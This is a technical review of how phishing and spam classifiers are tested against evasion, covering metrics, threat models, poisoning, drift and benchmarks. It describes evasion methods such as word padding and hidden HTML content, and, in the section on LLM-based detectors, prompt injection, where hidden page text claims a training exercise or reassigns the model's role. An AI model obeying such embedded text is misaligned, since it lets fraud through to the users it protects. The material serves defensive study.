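# Testing phishing and spam classifiers against evasion: current practice, shared benchmarks and comparability

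## What do phishing and spam classifiers do, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

Spam is unsolicited email, most of it advertising. Phishing is fraud in which the sender poses as a bank, an employer or a well-known website to obtain passwords, card numbers or other sensitive information. A phishing email usually links to a web page that imitates the real one, and the same fraud also arrives by text message. Many filters treat phishing as another kind of unwanted mail, but while a spammer only needs the recipient to read the advertisement, a phisher has to make the recipient believe in a false identity, which limits how far the phisher can distort the message or the page.

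A classifier is a program that assigns each item to a class, here malicious or legitimate. Most current filters learn the distinction from a training set of labeled past items.

### What the detectors read

Detectors differ mainly in which part of an item they take as input, and that choice also determines what an attacker has to change.

The oldest phishing and spam classifiers work on message text. A statistical spam filter splits an email into words and weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Newer text classifiers use language models instead of word counts. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes some models that researchers train further on emails and others that they only prompt.

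Web-page detectors often use the URL, the page's address, or the HTML, the source code from which a browser draws the page. Designers also build features by hand from information beyond the page itself. *A Study of Effectiveness of Brand Domain Identification Features for Phishing Detection* (2025) lists detectors that check for newly registered domains or consult WHOIS, the public register of domain owners. Such detectors are fast, and *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) cites one, a neural network that uses URL and page content, with a 98.2% detection rate. However, they do not analyze how the page looks on screen, and some phishing kits exploit this by showing their text as an image.

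Reference-based detectors examine how a page looks on screen. Phishpedia, for example, takes a screenshot of the page, finds the logo and compares it with a stored list of brand logos. If the logo matches a brand but the page's domain does not belong to that brand, Phishpedia reports the page as phishing. A related system, PhishIntention, also checks whether the page is designed to collect the visitor's login details.

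The most recent detectors pass a page's URL, HTML and screenshot to a large language model (LLM), which classifies the page, in some cases without a fixed list of brands. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) points out that this design feeds the attacker's text directly to the model, so a page can contain instructions meant for the detector.

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested six LLMs and two reference-based detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, on the same 19,131 real phishing pages and 243 legitimate sites. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, detected 93.9% of the phishing pages. Phishpedia detected 35.2%, although its accuracy was 99.2% in an earlier evaluation on more than 30,000 pages. Part of the gap arose because the original reference lists held only 53 of the 253 brands in the new collection. Phishpedia's detection rate rose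 to 43.2% after Ji and Kim extended the lists. On the legitimate sites, PhishIntention did best, with one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 raised seven and was inconclusive on another 54. These last counts are rough because the sample of legitimate sites was small, but the comparison shows that a detector's results can differ greatly between collections even without an attack.

### Counting the errors

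Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, trained a spam filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of messages from a linguistics mailing list together with the spam that the list received. On unaltered mail the filter produced these counts:

| | Flagged as spam | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 387 | 94 | 481 |
| Legitimate | 2 | 2,410 | 2,412 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the filter detects, here 387 of 481, or 80.5%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags, here 2 of 2,412, or 0.08%. The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious, here 16.6%, and it affects how many of a filter's alarms are genuine. Accuracy is the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly, here 96.7%, which is misleadingly high for a filter that misses nearly one spam message in five. Because most of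 the mail is legitimate, a filter that delivered everything would still be 83.4% accurate.

Most classifiers compute a score for each item and flag the item if the score passes a decision threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are legitimate items flagged by mistake, but lets more spam or phishing through. Dalvi and colleagues raised it by increasing the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam through. False positives fell from 2 to 1, and missed spam rose from 94 to 165. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding false positive rate.

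### A toy filter

Suppose a spam filter scores messages using four words. "Prize" adds 3 points, "claim" adds 2, "meeting" subtracts 2 and "Thursday" subtracts 1. Each of these words counts only once per message, and other words don't affect the score. The filter blocks any message that scores 3 or more. "Claim your prize" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds a line that mentions a meeting on Thursday. To a reader the offer is the same, but the score is now 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and the message gets through.

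An evasion attack is a change to a malicious item, made after the classifier has been trained, that causes the classifier to label the item legitimate. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps detecting malicious items when an attacker alters them within stated limits.

A second filter has the same threshold and the same weights for "prize" and "claim", but it subtracts only half a point each for "meeting" and "Thursday". Both filters correctly classify all the ordinary mail in a test where offers contain the first pair of words and office messages contain the second. But the padded offer scores 4 on the second filter and stays blocked. Testing on more ordinary mail of this kind would not reveal the difference, because the filters differ on messages that combine an offer with office words, and none of that mail does.

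Real statistical filters have the same structure with far more words. In naive Bayes, the standard method in early spam filtering, the score is

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

where the sum runs over the filter's word features. A word that is commoner in legitimate mail than in spam has a negative weight, and these are the words that an attacker wants. A word that merely looks harmless will not do. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found in 2005 that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already stuffing their mail with random words.

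The same experiments included a real counterpart to the two toy filters, in which the more accurate filter was easier to evade. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Both add up word weights, but maximum entropy training sets the weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It also had more words with large negative weights. An attacker who could test messages against the filters needed to add 9 words to get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, and 29 to get half past naive Bayes.

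*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) measures robustness by how much an attacker must change malicious items to evade the classifier. For a malicious item x, the attacker looks for an altered item x′ that minimises the amount of change c(x′, x), subject to g(x′) < 0, where g is the classifier's score measured from its threshold. For a spam filter, c is often the number of changed words. The average minimum change over all malicious items is the "hardness of evasion", and a higher value means a more robust classifier. In the toy example, the attacker must change two words to get the one spam past the first filter, and no combination of the available words gets it past the other. Zhang and colleagues also note that reducing a filter's vocabulary can make it markedly easier to evade without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

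Most studies report simpler measures than the minimum cost. Recall under attack is the share of all malicious items that the classifier still detects after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked items that evade the classifier, and a study has to state whether those include items it missed before the attack. Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each of its messages in the Ling-Spam dataset. The filter then missed all 481 spam messages, so its recall fell from 80.5% to zero. Its false positives stayed at 2, and its accuracy fell only to 83.3%.

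### What the attacker knows and may do

Those results hold for one attacker. A threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. The attack budget is the limit on changes, cost or queries. The result depends on what the attacker may do. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed the spammer only to replace words with synonyms, a version of the filter suited to that test still caught 73 of the 481 messages. Whether a test alters the real message or only the numbers computed from it is another assumption about what the attacker can change.

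The current reference for the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit items and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Real criminals seldom have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

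Early work on spam considered both kinds of attacker. Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering in 2004 as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. Their spammer knew every parameter of the filter, gained 20 units for each spam delivered and lost one unit for each added word, hence the limit of 20 words. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely have such knowledge. Their attacker had one spam and one legitimate message, and could query the filter for verdicts. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that such an attacker can find an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their tests on real filters, the attacker usually came within 17% of the minimum. That result excludes runs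 in which the attacker never found a starting point, which made up 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

Changing the threat model can reverse the ranking of two filters. Without any queries, Lowd and Meek needed 112 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get it past maximum entropy, so maximum entropy was the stronger filter here, though it was the weaker one against an attacker who could send queries. The 9-word attack took about 69,000 queries, which are worth making for someone about to send ten million messages but not for someone attacking a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

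A static attack set is a fixed collection of altered items made without reference to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defence. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that anticipated their spammer. It missed 93 of the padded messages, about as few as the plain filter missed on unaltered mail. However, the spammer had aimed those messages at the plain filter and knew nothing of the new one, so for the new filter they were a static set. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer would know nothing of the new filter. In the 2004 experiments, the two sides also took turns, with the spammer learning from the new filter's verdicts after each round. The filter's performance then swung between two levels and never settled. Words that the spam overused stopped working and dropped out of the attack, then became useful again once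 they were gone from the spam.

Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, which used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) draws on 3.8 million phishing emails collected over 13 months. It had to remove text hidden from the recipient before analysis, because phishing emails routinely include such text to get past filters.

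### Poisoning and drift

Evasion changes the item being classified, whereas poisoning changes the classifier by corrupting its training data. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it spam full of words from ordinary mail. When the filter next trained on its incoming messages, it learned to treat those words as signs of spam. By controlling 1% of the training messages, they made it block so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. Such an attack raises the false positive rate, which a test of evasion may not measure. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had found the same tendency in data from an earlier experiment.

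Data also change when nobody is trying to evade the classifier, which researchers call concept drift. For example, companies redesign their login pages, new brands appear, and fraudsters take up new writing tools. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that LLM-written phishing was closer in meaning to legitimate email than older phishing was. A fraudster who uses an LLM because it writes good English is contributing to drift, while one who rewrites a message until the filter accepts it is engaged in evasion, even though the two emails may look alike. Dalvi and colleagues distinguished the two by their cause, since in evasion the change in the data depends on the classifier. Their results also show that a classifier that copes with one may not cope with the other. A naive Bayes filter trained on Ling-Spam did only slightly worse on a different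 email collection than a filter trained on that collection, but adding 20 words defeated it completely.

Retraining on recent items is the usual remedy for drift, and it can help against evasion too. Under Lowd and Meek's strongest attack, their maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less spam. After retraining on attacked messages, it blocked almost exactly as much as before the attack. They retested it with the same word lists used in retraining, so the result does not cover an attacker who has since found new words. Regular retraining on incoming mail also made the poisoning attack on SpamBayes possible.

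## What should a test attacker be allowed to change, know and try?

The researchers who run an attack test also choose its threat model. They decide where the attacker makes changes, which edits count as leaving the fraud intact, what penalty each edit carries, and how much the attacker can find out about the detector. In several published tests, these decisions affected the result more than the choice of classifier did.

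### Editing the page or editing the numbers

A phishing-page detector usually turns the page into a list of numbers, called features, such as the length of the URL or the share of links that lead to other sites. The classifier receives only this list, so researchers can simulate an attack either by editing the page itself, as a phisher would, and letting the detector compute the features (a problem-space attack), or by changing the numbers directly (a feature-space attack). Changing the numbers is much easier, and it is the only option for many public datasets, because their creators published the features without the pages.

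Some combinations of feature values match no real page. A researcher can set the URL length to zero, for example, but every page has a URL. Changing one feature can also change others. If a phisher hides a long URL behind a link-shortening service, the URL features look more innocent, but the page's links to its original domain now seem to lead to another site, which makes other features look more suspicious. A test that changes only the URL length therefore simulates an attack that nobody can carry out.

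*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) ran both kinds of attack on the same 18 detectors. These were built from two collections of web pages (DeltaPhish and Zenodo), three feature sets (URL, HTML or both) and three types of classifier. The classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and a convolutional neural network.

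The researchers tested each detector against 12 attacks, in four families of three. In the family that is easiest to carry out, the attacker knows only a few of the detector's features and never queries it. This attacker shortens the URL, and either adds 50 invisible links to the page or rewrites the existing links. In the next family, the attacker makes similar changes but also knows the thresholds at which certain features begin to look suspicious. The other two families overwrite feature values. In one, the researchers tried to predict the values that a real edit would produce, while in the other they set the values without considering whether any page could have them.

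They repeated all this with 50 random draws of the training data. These are the average recall figures on 100 phishing pages for the detectors that used both URL and HTML features, when the attacker also targeted both:

| Collection | Classifier | No attack | Cheap edits to the real page and URL | Features overwritten freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaPhish | Logistic regression | 86% | 36% | 0% |
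| DeltaPhish | Random forest | 95% | 77% | 0% |
| DeltaPhish | Neural network | 95% | 84% | 4% |
| Zenodo | Logistic regression | 98% | 32% | 0% |
| Zenodo | Random forest | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| Zenodo | Neural network | 97% | 94% | 15% |

None of these detectors is worth deploying if judged by the last column. Logistic regression also collapses in the column before it, but the other two lose only between 3 and 18 points there.

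Feature-space tests are not reliably pessimistic, because predicted feature values can make an attack look either stronger or weaker than it is. Against logistic regression on DeltaPhish, real HTML edits by the better-informed attacker left recall at 73%, while the predicted feature values brought it down to 23%. Against the neural network on Zenodo, real edits to the URL and HTML lowered recall to 83%, while the predicted values left it at 99%.

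Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless defend feature-space tests. They argue that an attacker who has broken into the machine where the detector runs can overwrite features directly, so it doesn't matter whether any real page would produce them. The argument is sound, and they rank such attacks as far more demanding than editing a page. But this makes little sense for phishing, because someone who already controls the victim's computer has little need of a fake login page.

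The repeated runs also allowed a statistical test of whether each fall in recall was larger than chance would explain. On Zenodo, the neural network's recall fell from 97% to 94%, and the random forest's fell by the same amount on average. Only the neural network's fall was significant (p = 0.002, against 0.22 for the random forest), because the random forest's recall under attack varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points against 6. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attack did not affect the random forest, but the non-significant result does not show this.

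*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) extended the experiment with 24 more HTML changes that any phisher could make to a real page. One of these, adding a large amount of hidden content, cut the recall of the DeltaPhish random forest from 94.5% to 3.7%. Like the earlier edits, which had left the same type of detector at 77%, it required no queries and no access to the detector. The original finding that easy attacks often have small effects therefore reflects the particular attacks tested.

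It is also hard to predict which edits will work. When Yuan and colleagues encoded the HTML of the DeltaPhish pages, the detectors that used only HTML features caught every page. On the Zenodo dataset, the same encoding combined with one other small change reduced such detectors' recall to zero.

### Does the altered item still work as a fraud?

A phisher may be able to make an edit that evades the detector but have no use for it, because it breaks the page. The 24 changes include setting the size of the page's text to zero, which would make it unreadable to visitors, and deleting forms that send data to another site, which on many phishing pages would remove the means of collecting passwords.

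Yuan and colleagues sorted their changes by visibility. Eleven are invisible, nine are noticeable on a careful look and four are obvious. They allow visible changes because phishing succeeds with distracted people. This seems reasonable for a new background colour, but not for a missing form. The most damaging edit in their experiments was invisible, so a stricter rule about appearance would not have protected the detectors.

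The strictest check in use for web pages is identical rendering, which requires the altered page to look exactly like the original on screen. The evasion contest MLSEC imposed this check. A program can apply it to thousands of pages by comparing screenshots. However, it rejects some edits that visitors would tolerate, and it doesn't test whether the page still functions, so an altered login page can pass even if it no longer sends the password anywhere.

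*Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) relies on the design of its 14 kinds of HTML edit to preserve a page's appearance and behaviour, and explains why each kind should do so. It reports no comparison of the rendered pages. Each explanation is plausible, but scripts and style rules in real pages can interact with an inserted element, and any page that broke this way would still count as a successful attack.

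Text has no equivalent of the screenshot. The simplest substitute is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. It suits misspellings but is a poor measure of changes in meaning. Removing "not" and a space from "Do not share this code" takes four deletions and reverses the advice, while a faithful paraphrase may take dozens of edits.

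Semantic similarity is meant to handle paraphrase. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 indicates similar meanings. The check depends on another model, which may rate two messages about an unpaid invoice as nearly identical even though one no longer includes the request for payment.

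Asking people whether an altered message seems genuine and whether they would act on it comes closest to measuring what the attacker cares about. This is slow and expensive, and people who know they are in a study probably read more carefully than people clearing an inbox. A practical compromise would be to screen every altered message automatically and have people read a sample.

These distinctions affect how one reads the largest comparison of text attacks considered here. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural-network filters on each of three email collections. To choose which words to alter, they submitted words one at a time to one of the filters and recorded how spam-like it rated them. On the Enron collection, the word-level attacks applied to 3% of the words, and the character-level attacks altered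 30% of the characters in the chosen words. The table gives the accuracy of the weakest and the strongest of the six filters under each attack:

| Change | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Replace words with an "unknown word" marker | 55.4% | 88.8% |
| Delete words | 65.4% | 85.7% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| Replace words with antonyms | 96.4% | 98.7% |
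| Insert random characters | 63.7% | 85.4% |
| Swap neighbouring characters | 72.7% | 90.1% |

Hotoğlu and colleagues altered legitimate mail as well as spam, so these accuracies reflect both missed spam and false alarms and do not measure recall under attack. The accuracies still allow a rough comparison of the attacks.

Attacks that did more damage to the filters also tended to do more damage to the message. The most damaging change replaces a word with the marker that a filter uses internally for words outside its vocabulary, which a spammer can't type. The nearest real equivalent is a misspelling that isn't in the filter's vocabulary, so this attack is close to a feature-space one. A spammer can insert random characters, but at the 30% setting "localhost" became "loscahblhost", and an advertisement full of such words may attract few buyers. Deleting the most spam-like words may remove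 the offer itself. The antonym attack would fail a validity check even if it had fooled the filters, because it reverses the message's meaning.

Replacing words with synonyms preserves the meaning best, and it lowered no filter's score by more than 3.5 points. But many of the selected words had no synonym, so the attack changed very little text, and the small drops don't show that these filters withstand rewording.

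The sentence-level attack adds a sentence from legitimate mail to each spam message, much as Lowd and Meek added legitimate words. Five of the six filters stayed above 91% accuracy. The results table gives 59% for the sixth, a convolutional network, although the accompanying text describes all six as highly resilient.

Hotoğlu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the filters classified between 32% and 46% of them correctly, and the sixth 71%. These serious failures are a case of drift, because nobody had altered the messages to get past a filter.

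### Detectors that read more of the page

The edits that help an attacker depend on what the detector reads. Browsers don't display HTML comments, and a random forest that counts links ignores them, but a language model that receives the page's source code processes them.

*Clouding the Mirror* tests prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in a page to influence the model that examines it. The page had to keep working as a phishing site, and the added text had to be inconspicuous to visitors. The researchers made imitation login pages for ten brands and inserted each of 25 messages in each of eight places, producing 2,000 pages. The places included the page's metadata, comments, hidden elements, text in nearly the same colour as the background, and images. Some messages claimed that the page was part of a training exercise or research project. Others were meant to give the model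 a different role, make it refuse, break the format of its answer or occupy it with a pointless task.

Without the added text, all four models flagged every page. With the text added and a simple prompt asking whether the site was phishing, the attack success rate was 39.9% for GPT-5, 64.7% for Gemma 3, 65.1% for Grok 4 Fast and 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Those pages were artificial, but the attack also worked on 225 altered copies of 25 real phishing pages, with success rates from 52.0% to 77.8%. Text placed only in the URL, where there is little room for it, succeeded in up to a third of cases, though never against Gemma 3. The vendors have since released newer models.

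Requiring a page to render identically barely restricts this attacker, who can add a comment or a hidden element without changing what appears on screen. Improving the detector can even give the attacker more options, because a model that is better at reading images may recognise more phishing pages but is also more likely to read faint text that the attacker has added and a weaker model would miss.

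The attacker's goal can also vary. *Clouding the Mirror* counts an attack as successful whenever the model fails to return a valid verdict of phishing, including when it refuses or gives a malformed answer. Whether a refusal or malformed answer is an evasion depends on the rest of the system. The attacker succeeds if the system lets a page through when it gets no valid verdict, but only causes extra work if the system blocks the page or passes it to a person. To work out how many pages would have reached a victim, readers need separate rates for pages judged legitimate and pages that received no valid verdict.

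Defences had large effects on the attack success rate, but these differed between models. A more detailed prompt reduced the rate against GPT-5 to 10.1% but raised it against Grok 4 Fast to 76.2%. The researchers' own defence marks all page content as untrusted, supplies the brand's known domains and checks the format of the model's answer. It cut the rate to 0.3% for GPT-5, but Llama 4 Maverick still failed on 61.7% of the pages. With Gemma 3, the same defence raised the false positive rate on 250 ordinary legitimate websites from 6.5% to 25.2%, so part of its gain in robustness may come from flagging more pages of every kind as phishing.

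### The price of a change

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) weights each edit by how hard it is to make, whereas a simple count would treat adding a line of HTML and obtaining a ten-year-old domain as equally easy. Each website in its dataset is described by 30 features, each with a value of −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of legitimate sites). The attacker may only raise these values, which corresponds to removing suspicious signs. The attacker knows roughly what kinds of features detectors use but has no access to the model's parameters or scores.

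Raising a surface feature, such as the destinations of links or the page's security certificate, by one step counts as 1 unit. A step counts as 3 units for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and as 4 for infrastructure features such as the domain's age or traffic. One unit represents a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units represent one that takes several weeks. A stricter version of this scale does not allow infrastructure features to be raised all the way to +1.

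The minimal evasion cost of a detected phishing page is the lowest total weight of edits that make the classifier accept it. This adapts the minimum change that Zhang and colleagues measure by weighting each edit according to how long it takes. The survival rate S(B) is the share of detected phishing pages whose minimal evasion cost is greater than the budget B, so the classifier still catches them when the attacker's edits to each page total at most B.

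Allagan and colleagues compute the exact minimum by treating evasion as a shortest-path problem. Each combination of feature values is a point, and each permitted edit is a weighted link between two points. The program keeps a list of the points it can reach, sorted by total weight. It takes the point with the lowest total and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier labels it "legitimate", the search ends. Otherwise the program adds every point that is one edit further on, with its new total, and repeats. Because it always tests the lowest total first, the first evasion it finds has the lowest possible total. It gives up once the total would exceed 18 units.

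Consider a toy classifier with three features: links, certificate and domain age. It computes 2 × links + certificate + domain age, and accepts a page as legitimate if the total is above zero. A step costs 1 unit for links or certificate and 4 for domain age. For a page with suspicious links, a neutral certificate and a new domain, the search goes like this:

| Price so far | Links, certificate, domain age | Score | Verdict |
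|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, −1 | −3 | Phishing |
| 1 | 0, 0, −1 | −1 | Phishing |
| 1 | −1, +1, −1 | −2 | Phishing |
| 2 | 0, +1, −1 | 0 | Phishing |
| 2 | +1, 0, −1 | +1 | Legitimate |

The minimal evasion cost is 2, and the attacker never changes the high-cost feature. By the same method, a page starting at (0, 0, −1) has a minimal evasion cost of 1, and one starting at (−1, −1, −1) has a cost of 3. For these three pages, S(1) is 2/3, S(2) is 1/3 and S(3) is 0, and the median cost is 2.

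The real experiment compared logistic regression, random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, which build decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before. Their accuracy on unaltered data ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. On 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers detected, the median evasion cost was 2 for each classifier, so higher accuracy had not noticeably raised the cost of evasion. One of the boosted-tree classifiers still detected 22% of the sites when the attacker had a budget of 2 units, and 2% when the budget was 4. More than 80% of the edits in the lowest-cost attacks involved three surface features.

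Allagan and colleagues explain the agreement with a proposition about a cost floor. Let c be the cost of the cheapest possible edit, and suppose that a share α of the detected phishing pages can evade the classifier with a single edit at that cost. Then at least a share α of these pages have a minimal evasion cost of at most c. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c.

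Each page in that share has a route to evasion with cost c. A page's minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost among its routes, so it is at most c for all of these pages. They make up a share α of the total, which proves the first claim. If α is at least half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c, which proves the second.

This is correct, but it doesn't explain the median cost of 2. The minimum cost of an edit is 1, and only 31% of the sites could evade detection at that cost, so the proposition guarantees only that about 31% of the sites can evade detection with one minimum-cost edit. The median of 2 is an experimental result. Similarly, in the toy example, one page in three can evade detection at a cost of 1, while the median is 2. The proposition does explain the median in another experiment, which used only seven surface features. There, 62% of the sites evaded detection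 at a cost of 1, and the median was 1.

Allagan and colleagues also conclude that changing the classifier can't raise robustness above the floor unless the features or prices change too, but α depends on the classifier. If the toy classifier instead computes links + certificate + 3 × domain age, the page in the table now costs 6 units to disguise, with the same features and prices. However, the new classifier also flags a legitimate site with good links, a good certificate and a new domain, which the old one accepted. The classifier sometimes mattered in the real experiment too. With eight features, most of them related to infrastructure, and the stricter prices, the attacker failed on 17% to 19% of the sites against the three tree-based classifiers and on none against logistic regression.

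A more basic weakness is that the researchers assigned the effort scores themselves. When they doubled the score for surface edits, the median for one of the boosted-tree classifiers doubled to 4, so the original figure of 2 is meaningful only relative to their scale. They argue that the ordering matters more than the amounts, and obtaining a certificate is indeed quicker than obtaining a long-established domain. But the ordering has exceptions, since a phisher who plants a page on a hacked website acquires years of domain age at once.

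The dataset dates from 2015, and its fixed list of features omits newer signals such as visual similarity to a brand's page. It also contains only features, so the test takes place entirely in feature space. The search raises one feature at a time, with a separate penalty for each, whereas shortening a real URL improves some features and worsens others. Allagan and colleagues describe their attacker as weaker than a real one, since it can only remove suspicious signs. That would make their estimates of robustness too high, but only if a phisher could make every edit the search allows to a real page.

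### How much the attacker knows, and how many attempts they get

The argument for testing against a fully informed attacker is that designers can't control what attackers will learn. Some detectors run inside browsers, where anyone can reverse-engineer them. If a detector withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, it also withstands less informed attackers who are limited to the same edits. A detector that withstands a weak attacker might still fail against a slightly better one. In these white-box tests, researchers often use the model's internals to calculate gradients, which show which small changes lower its score fastest.

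Apruzzese and colleagues take the opposite view, that real phishers weigh effort and expense against benefits and that worst-case attackers are the exception. Phishing is cheap, and most attempts fail. A page that evades the detector still has to deceive a visitor, and it stops being useful once it appears on a blocklist. Someone who posts a link on social media doesn't know which detector each reader's device runs, so they can't practise on it. Studying a substitute detector takes time, and the defender can undo the work by retraining. They cite one attack, on a detector that runs on the user's own device, that took more than 24 hours of constant queries.

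Evidence from real attacks partly supports this. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts to evade a commercial detector with simple image edits, which require no gradients. But their sample consisted of attempts that the detector scored as uncertain, so it left out any that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate. Simple methods can also be effective, as Yuan and colleagues showed in their experiments with hidden content.

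The argument about the effort that queries require is weaker. Montaruli and colleagues tested a black-box attacker who sees the detector's confidence score for each submitted page. The attacker tries edits one at a time, keeps those that lower the score, and can make at most 36 queries per page. The researchers ran this attack on the DeltaPhish collection against the three types of classifier from *SpacePhish*, each with HTML features alone and with URL features added. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell to zero for all six detectors. By comparison, adding 50 hidden links without making any queries lowered recall only from 97% to 96% for the random forest with both feature sets.

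Part of that difference comes from the larger choice of edits rather than from the queries. Even so, an attacker with far from complete knowledge did as much damage as a fully informed one could have done, and needed a few dozen queries instead of a day's worth. This result depends on the attacker seeing the classifier's score. Many filters reveal only whether they accepted or blocked an item, which gives the attacker less information at each step. Montaruli and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted to such filters but did not test this.

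A comparison with exact search also indicates that full knowledge may add little. Allagan and colleagues replaced their shortest-path search with a simpler one limited to 50 queries. With a budget of 2 units, the boosted trees still detected 30% of the sites, compared with 22% under the exact search. With 500 queries, they detected 23%. Even an unsophisticated attacker has little to discover about a detector that relies on a few easily changed features.

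Email also gives attackers more opportunity to practise than a link on social media does. The recipient's address often reveals the provider, so a sender can open an account there and watch which test messages arrive. Attackers also don't have to find a new successful edit for every page or message. *Clouding the Mirror* notes that they can reuse the same short piece of text across many sites. The economic argument therefore applies much more to a phisher who prepares one page by hand than to someone who supplies many other phishers.

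As with Lowd and Meek's spam filters, the ranking of two phishing-page detectors can depend on what the attacker knows. On DeltaPhish, the neural network had higher recall than the random forest against low-effort edits (84% to 77%). When Apruzzese and colleagues let the attacker know the feature thresholds, the random forest had higher recall (92% to 87%). Both detectors caught more pages from this better-informed attacker, who used the extra knowledge to choose different edits but could not check whether they worked.

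## Which shared tests exist, and what does each leave out?

A shared test fixes some of the choices that researchers otherwise make themselves when they test their own detector against their own attacks, so everyone who uses it has the same data, attacks or scoring. Several such tests exist for phishing and spam classifiers, but none fixes everything an attack experiment needs. The large collections of emails and pages come without attacks, and the one contest with human attackers did not let anyone enter a detector. Newer tools generate attacks automatically, but two laboratories that run the same tool will usually test on different items.

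### Collections without an attacker

The oldest shared tests are for email. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that NIST organises, included a spam track from 2005 to 2007, and the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) held a filtering challenge in 2008. All the filters in each test classify the same mail, so their results are comparable. But spammers had written that mail with other filters in mind, and nobody rewrote it to evade the filters being tested.

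Researchers still use these messages, although current language models detect them easily. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six LLM agents that manage an inbox. Some of its phishing emails came from a compilation of public collections that includes the TREC and CEAS messages. All six agents detected every email from that compilation, so those emails can't be used to rank them. The TREC and CEAS messages have also been public for well over a decade, so the models may have been trained on many of them.

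Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) built *PhreshPhish*, which they believe is the largest public collection of phishing websites. The updated version covers July 2024 to December 2025 and holds about 250,000 phishing pages and 367,000 legitimate ones, each with its URL and HTML. The phishing URLs came from reporting services such as PhishTank. Most of the legitimate URLs came from the browsing records of people who use the security product Webroot, so they resemble what people actually visit.

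The design is meant to stop detectors from scoring well for the wrong reasons. Dalton and colleagues sorted the pages by date and kept the latest 30% for testing, so no detector can learn from pages newer than those it has to classify. Phishers often build many sites from the same kit, so a later page can still be a near-copy of an earlier one. They therefore compared the wording and code of each test page with the training pages and discarded test pages that were too similar. The researchers also removed near-duplicates within the test set and added about 1,000 legitimate pages from the 173 most imitated brands.

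They then made the test harder by discarding some of the phishing pages that three of their baseline detectors recognised with high confidence. This slightly distorts the published comparison between those detectors and an LLM. The LLM was not used to choose which pages to discard, so the removal lowers its score less than theirs.

From the remaining pages, Dalton and colleagues drew 975 smaller test sets with base rates of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. A set with a low base rate contains very few phishing pages, and the result depends heavily on which ones it happens to include. They therefore drew 586 sets at the lowest rate and only five at the highest. The next table gives each detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, at the threshold where it catches 90% of the phishing pages:

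| Detector | 24% phishing (full benchmark) | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 89.6% | 59.5% | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| Small neural network | 90.5% | 61.4% | 23.4% | 1.6% |
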